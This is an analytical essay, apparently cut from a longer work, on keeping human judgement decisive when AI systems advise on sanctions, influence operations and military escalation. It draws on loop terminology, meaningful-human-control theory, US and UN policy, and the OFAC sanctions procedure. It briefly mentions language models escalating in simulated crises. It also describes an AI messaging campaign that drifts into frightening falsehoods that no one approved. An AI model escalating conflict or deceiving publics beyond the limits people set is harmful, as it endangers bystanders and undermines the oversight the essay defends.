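# Keeping human judgement decisive when AI advises on sanctions, influence operations and military escalation

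## What it means for a person to decide when AI advises

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence for some of the work behind foreign and security policy, including sifting intelligence, forecasting what an adversary will do, ranking or recommending responses, and drafting papers for decision-makers. Software that does any of this but leaves the formal decision to a person is called a decision-support system. Erskine and Miller (2026) give early examples in *Computer says, “war”*, which introduces a collection of research articles on AI and the decision to go to war. The consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks, and in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to open their models to American defence or intelligence work. Officials who describe such systems tend to add that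 a person stays in charge, but it is not obvious what that requires.

### One memo, from evidence to signature

In an invented case, a neighbouring state's coastguard seizes a merchant ship, and a foreign ministry has until the evening to respond. A decision-support system selects forty items from nine thousand intelligence reports, cables and press items. It scores three responses: freezing the assets of the company that runs the neighbour's main port, starting a messaging campaign aimed at the neighbour's public, or sending a frigate to escort the next ship. The asset freeze scores highest. The system drafts a memo with two pages on the freeze and a paragraph on each of the other responses. A deputy minister opens the memo at twenty to seven, finds nothing wrong with it, and signs it at seven.

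The law gives this decision to the deputy minister. Nobody pressed her, she could have refused, and a parliamentary committee asking who froze the assets would be given her name. But earlier choices had shaped the memo she read. One of the discarded reports suggested that the coastguard crew had acted without orders from their capital, which would have made all three responses look rash. A year earlier, a contractor's engineer had chosen the tradeoff weight used in the scores, which set how much hardship for the port's workers counted against pressure on their government. The memo did not include the option of a quiet telephone call to the neighbour's foreign minister, because nobody had entered it.

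She knew none of this. If the frigate had scored highest, she would have read two pages about it and signed those instead. She would have signed whichever option ranked first, so the ranking determined the outcome even though she had full legal authority over it.

Software may change ministers' decisions less than its critics suggest. Ministers signed papers they had not researched long before anyone had a computer, and the staff who filter, rank and draft have blind spots of their own. A system that reads nine thousand reports may find one that a tired analyst would have missed, and Erskine and Miller, who worry about these systems, grant that machine learning can find patterns in data that no person could. But a deputy minister who doubts a paper can ring the analyst who wrote it and ask what he left out, and he may volunteer a misgiving that she had not thought to ask about. With software,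 she can ask only in the ways that somebody built into it. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in such a process refer to a "loop". A human is in the loop when an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts without anyone's approval or supervision.

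The deputy minister was in the loop, which suggests that being in the loop guarantees too little. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds a "human in the loop" in a 1965 NASA review and argues that the US military should stop using the idea to judge its AI. He objects partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver might use cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, she is in the loop, since she steers and chose to switch the device on. She is on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next car.

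DiNapoli's other complaint, which matters more here, is that the terms set no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. Someone who presses a button each time a light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who has studied the case for a week. His example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A person certifies the target, but a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, near the limit of human reaction time.

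The same pattern appears in older air defence systems in many countries. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, found that their operators, whether in or on the loop, often have only a couple of seconds to decide on the use of force. Automation has left them with little to do until they must act very fast on the output of a system they struggle to understand. She counts these difficulties among the factors in failures that brought down civilian airliners and killed friendly troops. A ministry official with hours to decide avoids the worst of this, but the deputy minister had only twenty minutes.

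### Advice is not the same as an autonomous weapon

Most public argument about machines and the use of force concerns autonomous weapons, and people can easily apply its terms to AI advice without noticing what changes. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the definition includes weapons a supervisor can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, therefore draws the line between the two at the judgement about targets.

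A UN expert group drew a similar boundary in its draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, and added that having a person set the target parameters beforehand is not enough to exclude a weapon from the category. Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

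With decision support, a person must approve an action before it happens. This is a real difference with legal consequences, some of them odd. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapons, so, as DiNapoli points out, it does not cover software that nominates targets. According to press reports, Israel used such software in Gaza, a platform called the Gospel that recommends targets to human analysts. Even if an analyst approved its recommendations without looking at them, the software would still count as advisory, because the distinction depends on who gives formal approval, however little judgement that person exercises.

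International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons and do not cover software that advises a minister on whether to freeze assets or send a frigate. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), from Human Rights Watch, reports that in September 2026 the UN expert group affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group's final text, however, dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Two months later the treaty's member states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

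### Three conditions for a decisive judgement

A person's judgement is decisive when she has the authority to refuse, enough understanding to have a reason to refuse, and enough time and alternatives to act on that reason. She needs all of these. A deputy minister who has the authority but doesn't understand the recommendation has no reason to refuse, so he signs. An official who understands that the recommendation is bad, but has four minutes and no alternative, will probably sign too.

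These conditions have precedents in the debate on weapons. DiNapoli sets out four definitions of adequate human control that expert and humanitarian organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. The definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, came closest to including all of the conditions. It required a commander to be aware of the whole situation, have time to deliberate on the target, and have a means of quickly calling off the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions by trained people but did not list a power to intervene.

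An official's authority to refuse an AI's recommendation depends on office practice as well as law. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a ten-page justification to a superior who dislikes delay, she has less authority than her job description suggests.

To understand the system, the deputy minister needed to know what kinds of report the filter tends to discard, what the score counts and how heavily, and where the system has gone wrong before. That does not require reading the code. A soldier can use a mortar well without knowing Newtonian physics, as DiNapoli observes, though no army would hand him one whose own developers did not understand how it worked. Users of an opaque system cannot get this information or find out why it gave a particular output, because the system is too complex, secret or, as is often the case in national security, both. DiNapoli imagines an intelligence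 analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and words the request with care, so she appears to control the result. Her control is an illusion if poor testing or an opaque design has left even the developer unable to understand how the platform arrives at its list.

A decision-maker needs both time and alternatives, because either is of little use alone. Someone who has an hour to consider a memo with only one serious option can do little except agree. The alternatives must include doing nothing and asking for more work, and somebody must have developed them far enough that choosing one is not reckless.

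### Meaningful human control

These conditions aim at what is commonly called meaningful human control, a phrase that entered diplomacy through a briefing paper for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. States have never agreed on what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most careful philosophical account. It starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action, in the sense that makes her answerable for it, if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone who acts from a phobia causes her action but does not control it in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control,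 tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must do this in counterfactual cases as well as the actual one. If a commander will not attack when children are present, for example, the system must report children if there are any, report none if there are none, and change its behaviour accordingly. A correct report on one occasion is not enough, because it could be correct by luck.

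One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures rather than the animal its users cared about. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system that picks out companies for sanctions could fail in the same way if it learned, for example, that past targets used the same accounting firm. It might score well on old cases for as long as that coincidence lasted.

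Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails even when nobody acts in bad faith. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. Commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, and the result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody properly answers for the harm. The ministry had the same problem on a small scale. The engineer knew that his number for the port workers' hardship was a guess and thought of it as a placeholder, while the deputy minister knew that she would answer for the decision but had no idea that the number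 existed.

Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why she is guilty. Control also does not require anyone to be close to the final act. The system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator, and the person who satisfies the tracing condition may have acted years earlier.

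DiNapoli holds that people can exert control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and that less involvement in one role demands more in another. In his view, when C-RAM fires automatically, it applies the judgement of the engineers who worked out beforehand what an incoming threat looks like. He also rejects the argument that human control is a fiction because machines process more data than people can check. He compares the person in charge to a conductor, who does not have to play every instrument.

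The conductor example is a fair reply to the view that an official must redo the machine's work. The argument from design and testing applies less well here. Engineers can test a gun against many mortar rounds because the rounds resemble one another, but they have nothing comparable to test against for a seized ship on a particular evening, with a particular government on the other side. A simpler problem is that tracing requires only that someone in the chain understood and took responsibility. Where the law names a minister, the minister must do both, and her signature does not become a decision because an engineer understands the system well.

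### Sanctions, influence operations and escalation

The three responses in the ministry's memo stand for three kinds of decision.

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes to pressure a foreign state, or people and firms connected with it. The central act is designation, which places a named person, company or vessel on a list. Banks then freeze accounts and partners break off contracts. Software can search ownership records and payments for candidates and rank them, but the ranking does not settle whether a particular company should be listed, given who works there.

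An influence operation is an organised effort by a state to change what a foreign audience believes or does. It may be open, like a broadcast under the government's name, or covert, like accounts whose owners pose as local citizens. AI can choose the audience, write the messages and adjust them to the response. Somebody still has to decide whether to run the campaign and whether to lie in it.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not, up to the use of nuclear weapons. It includes the resort to force, which is a state's decision whether and when to go to war. Erskine and Miller see two ways AI could enter that decision. Decision-support systems may supply predictions and recommendations while people still make the final decision. Automated self-defence may take the decision away from people, for example if autonomous vehicles from two navies react to each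 other under water, or if software responds to a cyber attack on its own. With decision support, they fear that leaders will mistake fluent output for reasoned judgement and defer to it.

All these decisions carry moral weight, partly because the harm falls on people who did not seize the ship, such as the dockworker who loses his wages, the family reading invented news and the sailor on the frigate. The effects are also hard to reverse. Taking a company off a sanctions list does not bring it back from bankruptcy, a correction seldom reaches everyone who believed the falsehood, and after the first deaths at sea neither government is free to act as though nothing had happened. The choices also depend on values about which reasonable people differ: how much hardship a population should bear for its government's conduct, whether a democracy may deceive a foreign public, and what risk of war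 a merchant ship is worth. Intelligence reports cannot settle these questions, yet anyone who ranks the three responses has assumed an answer to each.

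## Sorting the decisions a person must make

A minister cannot read nine thousand reports, and few people would want AI to decide whose bank account to freeze, so a ministry has to divide the work between people and AI. It makes more sense to sort the steps within each activity than to allow AI in sanctions, for instance, and forbid it in targeting, because each of those activities mixes work that AI does well with choices that nobody should give it.

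### Splitting a decision into steps

Each response in the ministry's memo involves six steps. A person or a machine must collect evidence, identify whom it concerns, predict what an action would do, weigh the predicted effects, order the action, and review the result. For the asset freeze, collecting means gathering port records and payment data, and identifying means establishing who owns the port company. Predicting means estimating how far a freeze would sway the neighbour's government and how many dockworkers would lose their wages. Weighing means judging whether that influence justifies the lost wages. The deputy minister orders the freeze by signing it, and review begins when the company writes to say that the ministry has named the wrong owner.

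The law made the order a reserved decision, meaning one that a named person must make and may not hand to a machine. It did not bar software from the earlier steps, including the weighing.

The steps are sometimes hard to separate. A program that gives each response a single score combines prediction and weighing in one calculation, and the minister cannot do the weighing until an engineer separates the two. If the supplier cannot or will not separate them, the ministry should treat the whole calculation as weighing.

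### Scoring the steps

For each step, an official can ask what would happen if the software were wrong and nobody noticed before acting. She scores the answer from 0 to 2 on four counts. Severity is how bad the total harm would be across all the cases the software handles. Permanence is how hard the harm would be to reverse. Reach is how much of it would fall on bystanders. Dispute is how much informed people would disagree about the right answer even if they agreed on the facts.

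If a step scores 2 for dispute and 2 for anything else, the ministry reserves it for a named person. Any other step with a 2 is restricted, which means software may do the work within stated limits, but a person checks the output against the original material before anything depends on it. Software can do the remaining steps alone, with occasional spot checks. Removing duplicates from nine thousand reports would be one of these steps, but deciding which reports to discard would not, because a discarded report may be the one about the coastguard crew.

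Adding up the four scores would be simpler, but a low score for reach could then cancel out a high one for severity. A total would also count a point of reach as equal to a point of severity, which is the kind of tradeoff weight the deputy minister never saw. The thresholds are also a judgement, and a ministry might reasonably set them differently. When two officials give different dispute scores, the higher one should stand, because their disagreement is some evidence for it.

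Here is how three steps from the ministry's options come out.

| Step | Severity | Permanence | Reach | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions: identify the port company's owner | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Restrict |
| Messaging: adjust the messages during the campaign | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Reserve, then split |
| Strike: order the frigate to fire on a shore battery | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Reserve |

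In the sanctions step, software searches company registers and concludes that the port operator belongs to the interior minister's brother. If the software has found a different man with the same name, the ministry freezes the accounts of an unconnected firm and several hundred dockworkers go unpaid. Officials can lift the freeze, though perhaps not before the firm fails. But who owns a company is a question of fact, and the deputy minister knows less about company registers than her analysts do. She can leave this decision to an analyst, who must open the register entries and confirm the match before the name enters the memo.

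In the messaging step, software tries different versions of a message on small groups of readers and sends out more of whichever they share most. If frightening messages do best, by the end of the week the campaign may be telling coastal towns that their own government plans to abandon them, a claim nobody in the ministry chose to make. The step is reserved for a person, although it looks technical, because whether a state may frighten a foreign public with a falsehood is a question of values. However, with four thousand versions, no official can approve each one.

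The remedy is to split the step again. A named official decides what the campaign may claim, whom it may address and which fears it must not exploit, and the software varies the wording, length and timing within those limits. This works only if someone can check the messages against the limits. If the software writes faster than people can check, the campaign has to slow down until they can keep up.

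In the strike step, the ministry has sent the frigate, and a battery on the neighbour's coast has aimed its radar at the ship. Firing on the battery could kill people and start a war, and it scores 2 on every count. An earlier step, estimating how many civilians live near the battery, is mostly a question of fact and is classed as restricted. Deciding how many civilian deaths would be acceptable is a matter of weighing, and a person must still do it.

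### Why reserve a decision at all

If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, reserving decisions for officials needs a justification. One possible justification is democratic authority. Voters can remove a government that impoverishes a port town to send a political signal, and a parliament can summon the minister responsible, but neither has such power over software that ranks the options.

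However, ministers already leave many decisions to unelected civil servants, and a minister could authorise a scoring rule in the same way. That seems right for routine applications of a settled rule. Settling the rule cannot be delegated in this way, because people elect governments to decide how much hardship a population should bear. Under the argument from authority, a person must therefore decide the weights, the limits and any departure from them, but a minister need not study every file. The named person can be an official who answers to her.

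Another reason to have a person decide is that somebody should be open to blame. People usually take more care when they must answer for the result, and those harmed by a decision need someone to sue, dismiss or vote out. But blame improves a decision only if the person blamed could have decided otherwise. A ministry could also keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame, and the deputy minister would have served that purpose.

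The argument from repeated error is that a faulty model makes the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas a biased analyst affects only the cases they handle. Suppose two analysts each misread one document in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will misread the same document about once in a hundred. A model that misreads one document in twenty is more accurate than either analyst, but a second copy of it will misread the same documents, so both copies will be wrong about one document in twenty.

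People share errors too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts in several governments wrongly concluded that Iraq had banned weapons. Engineers can also correct a model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with four hundred analysts. But someone has to notice the error first, and an official who reads only the model's summary is unlikely to. The risk of shared errors is therefore a reason for human review only if the reviewer has her own evidence.

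People are biased and slow, and they get tired, which is an argument against reserving decisions for them. Where a question has a right answer, as in identifying an owner, a ministry can count the errors that analysts and software make and use whichever does better, or both together. It cannot test the weighing of tradeoffs this way, because nobody has a list of correct tradeoffs to compare with the software's choices. A model trained on past decisions would probably repeat the biases of the officials who made them.

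The objection that a rival may not wait is harder to answer. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, reported by The Cipher Brief, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a planned space-based interceptor. It would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys and several munitions. No official can deliberate usefully in that time. Delay is also risky in less urgent cases. In September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

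Michael's example is sound but narrow. The interceptor would destroy a missile with nobody on board, and people can still decide beforehand when to switch it on and what it may fire at. Officials can usually prepare a sanctions listing over days or weeks. An owner who hears of it may move his money in an afternoon, but secrecy is a better remedy for that than faster approval. In a military crisis, if each side deliberates less because the other has, both lose time in which they might discover a mistake. Language models have also escalated in some simulated crises.

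Hegseth's memo also shows how a remedy for delay can change a decision. It covers the approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. That may be a sensible way to reduce red tape, but the same rule for strikes or sanctions would weaken an official's authority to refuse.

Speed and accuracy are thus good reasons to let AI do much of the collecting, identifying and predicting, and take a few defensive actions under conditions that people have set. They are much weaker reasons to let it weigh competing considerations.

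### Plummer's three tiers

*Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (Plummer, 2025) makes the most direct proposal for sorting these activities. Morgan Plummer, a former US defence official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, writes about contests between states that stop short of open war. He starts from the political theorist Michael Walzer's argument that each sphere of life has its own moral logic and that injustice follows when people confuse the spheres. For Plummer, diplomacy rests on persuasion, information work on truth, military action on necessity and proportionality, and economic exchange on fairness and consent. He worries that AI is too portable, since people can take a model from the sphere where it belongs and use it in one where it does not.

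He sorts uses into three tiers. The prohibited tier contains large-scale deception with deepfakes, invented personas and AI-amplified propaganda, along with interference in another state's democratic processes and surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones. The restricted tier contains sanctions enforcement, models that predict an adversary's wartime decisions, and automated detection of disinformation campaigns. Policymakers must be able to audit these uses, which should be limited in scope and clearly attributable. The permissive tier contains early warning, protection of critical infrastructure, and detection of foreign disinformation.

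Disinformation detection therefore appears in two tiers. This may be a slip, since Plummer says his lists are not exhaustive and are meant to offer a way of thinking. But it matters in practice, because the same term covers a program that flags foreign accounts for an analyst, which is close to harmless, and one that flags a country's own citizens as foreign agents, which is not.

Sanctions enforcement has a similar problem. The term covers tracing payments, which software does well, and could also cover choosing whom to punish. Enforcement also depends on monitoring the finances of civilians, many of whom live far from any conflict zone, so the prohibited tier, read literally, would forbid part of what the restricted tier allows.

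Plummer supports the ban on using AI to deceive foreign publics because such campaigns damage American credibility and invite others to reply in kind. Both reasons apply equally to false stories that people write, so a government that accepts them should presumably stop deceiving foreign publics by any means. A government that rejects them will want another reason to treat AI differently. Scale is a plausible reason, since one office with a language model can run more invented personas than a large staff could without it, but then the rule should include a threshold. Others will object that rivals already run such campaigns and would offer nothing in return for restraint.

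Even so, Plummer's tiers address whether a government should run the campaign at all, while the scores cover only who should take each step. An official should settle Plummer's question first, because careful human approval does not make an illegitimate operation legitimate.

### American rules on military AI

Governments have set some limits of their own. The best-known American one is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because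 it is a departmental policy.

The Pentagon has signalled that it will. At the hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The group responsible for fielding drones in large numbers was asking for $55 billion, up from $225 million a year earlier. Michael replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries could now do and what the United States had learned in Iran. He wanted it to recognise different levels of risk. That is reasonable, because a machine that hunts for mines does not need the same rule as one that hunts for people.

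In June, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

The Biden administration had drawn a longer list in October 2024, in a framework that accompanied its own national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to make final decisions on a person's immigration status. They could not circulate intelligence analysis that rested solely on AI output without warning its readers. They also could not remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule to the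 warnings and assessments a president would rely on before giving an order.

The list has almost certainly lapsed. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced NSM-25, and *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes the rescission as also covering the associated guidance. Some of the conduct on the list is still unconstitutional. Trump's memorandum has a shorter list, which, according to Mondaq's summary, bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, and the list has no equivalent of the 2024 rule on warning readers of intelligence reports.

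Observers disagree about the direction of the change. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), considers the memorandum's references to civil liberties lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025. Klare is also considering a separate order on AI security from the same week, so the two disagree less than they seem to. In 2024 the United States had a written list of the decisions a person must make, and it now has a thinner one.

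Congress may adopt a firmer standard. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies some of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association, people must be able to supervise a system, intervene in it or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data, and the Pentagon must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. It assigns testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

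The committee's text would forbid using AI for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, in a separate bill, to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's text would not do so. Of the six steps, the committee's ban covers the order but not the identifying, predicting and weighing that come before it.

None of this is law. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee sent its bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the overall cost. Eight days later, the House narrowly passed its own version, which MeriTalk says includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

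The two chambers must still agree on a single text. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and politically complicated. If the present Congress does not finish the bill before the new Congress sits in January, the bill dies and work on the framework has to start again.

### Nuclear weapons and the understandings with China

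The clearest international statement on which decisions humans must make also concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement with no legal force or means of verification, and it too concerned the final decision.

A year later the UN General Assembly adopted, by a large majority, a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control. It called for people to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding.

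Trump and Xi then reached a wider understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Describing it on television the next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account was more general. Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua, repeated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

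Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war, but it requires less. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as the deputy minister was, and nobody has said which military actions count as major. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

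### The Geneva conference

While the two presidents were meeting, the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful arms, were in Geneva arguing over autonomous weapons. They finished early on 21 November with the two-year mandate. According to Anews, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

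Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding text, and around a hundred states supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* relays a Guardian report that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were willing to support one. Some delegates said existing humanitarian law was enough. Supporters of a protocol replied that these weapons raise new problems, and Human Rights Watch had argued beforehand that armed forces would make the weapons part of their practice while diplomats talked.

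The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of drafting. At about two in the morning, the proposal still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and delegates murmured that its team had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

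Observers disagree about how much this matters. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement that still allowed for a binding treaty. Løvold thinks it gave Russia and the United States a veto over any such treaty. An earlier change may matter more for AI that advises people. In September, according to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates removed a requirement from the expert group's draft that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The requirement was one of the few proposals that dealt with a step before the order.

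### Rules for sanctions and influence operations

Almost all of these lines concern the use of force. The EU's AI Act is broader, and its article on human oversight of high-risk civilian systems comes close to the conditions for a decisive judgement. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

The Act does not apply, however, to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also bans some manipulative techniques and requires labels on deepfakes, but the same exemption would cover a state's messaging campaign. It would often cover the choice of sanctions targets too, although a ministry might struggle to describe sanctions on a corrupt foreign mayor as a matter of national security.

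Data protection law has the nearest rule for sanctions. With some exceptions, EU institutions may not make a decision that has legal effects on a person solely by automated processing. That seems to stop the Council of the EU, which adopts the EU's sanctions lists, from letting software alone designate someone. European regulators have also said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. But the rule protects people, not companies or ships, and it does not cover software that filters and ranks candidates before an official properly considers them.

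American law names the officials who may impose sanctions and requires the president to approve covert action, but it does not set out how much of the work leading up to those decisions software may do. Trump's memorandum was addressed to several officials, including the Treasury secretary, whose department runs most American sanctions, but the prohibitions that Mondaq lists do not mention sanctions designations or foreign influence campaigns. Plummer's tiers would cover both, but no government has adopted them. For now, a ministry that wants a person to weigh decisions on sanctions and influence operations has to write its own rule.

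## Human decisions in sanctions

A ministry that writes its own rule for sanctions has to know where in the process people make decisions. The American procedure is a good example because government auditors have described it step by step. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs it and keeps the main blacklist, the list of Specially Designated Nationals. Americans must freeze any property they hold for a person on the list and, with few exceptions, may not do business with that person. The same applies to any company in which listed persons together own half or more, even if OFAC has never named it. Foreign banks often drop listed customers too, because they don't want to risk losing access to the dollar.

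### Choosing a target and building a file

OFAC runs more than 30 sanctions programmes, each with its own legal criteria, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026). The choice of programme determines what officials must show about a target and affects what the target would have to do to get off the list. According to Mondaq's *Too Big To Sanction?*, OFAC listed the Russian bank VTB under the Russia programme in 2022 and designated it again in September 2026 for helping Iran evade sanctions. A settlement over Ukraine would presumably no longer be enough to get VTB off the list.

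Officials choose sanctions targets in meetings. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *TFI’s Ukraine-/Russia-related Sanctions Program Complied With Requirements* (2024), OFAC discusses candidates with Treasury leaders and with other departments under the National Security Council. They ask whether a designation would serve the policy and what unintended effects it might have. OFAC summarises the answers in a "target matrix", which rates the likely impact as low, moderate or high.

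AI could compare a target's conduct with the criteria of 30 sanctions programmes faster than a lawyer, and it could estimate how an asset freeze would affect a firm's suppliers. But software should not assign a rating such as "moderate", because that rating, like the scores in the ministry's memo, combines a prediction of the effects with a judgement about how much they matter.

People should also set the aim of the sanctions. In a speech that the White House published in January 2025, a departing adviser argued that officials should define an achievable objective before they impose sanctions and explain how the measure would change the target's decisions. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has promised to use sanctions "explicitly and aggressively for immediate maximum impact", according to Paul, Weiss' *Economic Sanction and Anti-Money Laundering Developments*. Software could help maximise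 the impact on a target even if no one had decided what the sanctions should achieve.

Once OFAC has a target, an investigator gathers evidence from company records, banks, press reports, foreign governments and intelligence agencies. The investigator has to establish "reason to believe" that the target meets the programme's criteria, a far lower standard than a criminal court requires. The evidence goes into an evidentiary memorandum with supporting exhibits, which OFAC's reviewers work from and its lawyers use if the target sues.

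AI probably has most to offer in the investigation. It can read registers in languages the investigator does not know, trace ownership through a chain of shell companies and draft the memorandum. But it can also attach one person's record to someone else with the same name. The U.S. Treasury Department's privacy assessment includes a checklist of controls that keep records accurate. Treasury did not tick the box for measures to ensure that information merged from several sources all relates to the same person. It ticked "other" and described checks on data entry, such as fields that accept only certain values, which would catch a mistyped date but not a mistaken identity. Investigators may well check identities by hand, since the form describes software rather than their working habits. A ministry that added AI to this step would need to make that check compulsory.

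OFAC can also freeze assets first and finish investigating afterwards, a power it used in 2001 and has recently revived. Kendler-Kretsch (2025), in *Targeting Dynamic Illicit Financing Networks with Blocked Pending Investigation (BPI) Listings*, welcomes the power's speed against networks that keep reorganising. But it would combine badly with AI, because if officials froze a firm's assets when software flagged it, the firm would be harmed before anyone had assembled the evidence to justify the freeze.

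### Approval, exemptions and removal

The file goes up through OFAC's managers and lawyers and then, usually, to the Justice and State Departments. The director of OFAC signs the order that freezes the assets, though in some cases the Treasury secretary gives the final approval. OFAC then issues a press release, adds the name to the list and publishes an official notice. Software could help the reviewers by searching for contradictions between the memorandum and its exhibits. It would help less if the same model had drafted the memorandum, because the model would probably miss the same things twice. The reviewers should decide whether the evidence is good enough and, if it is, whether to go ahead.

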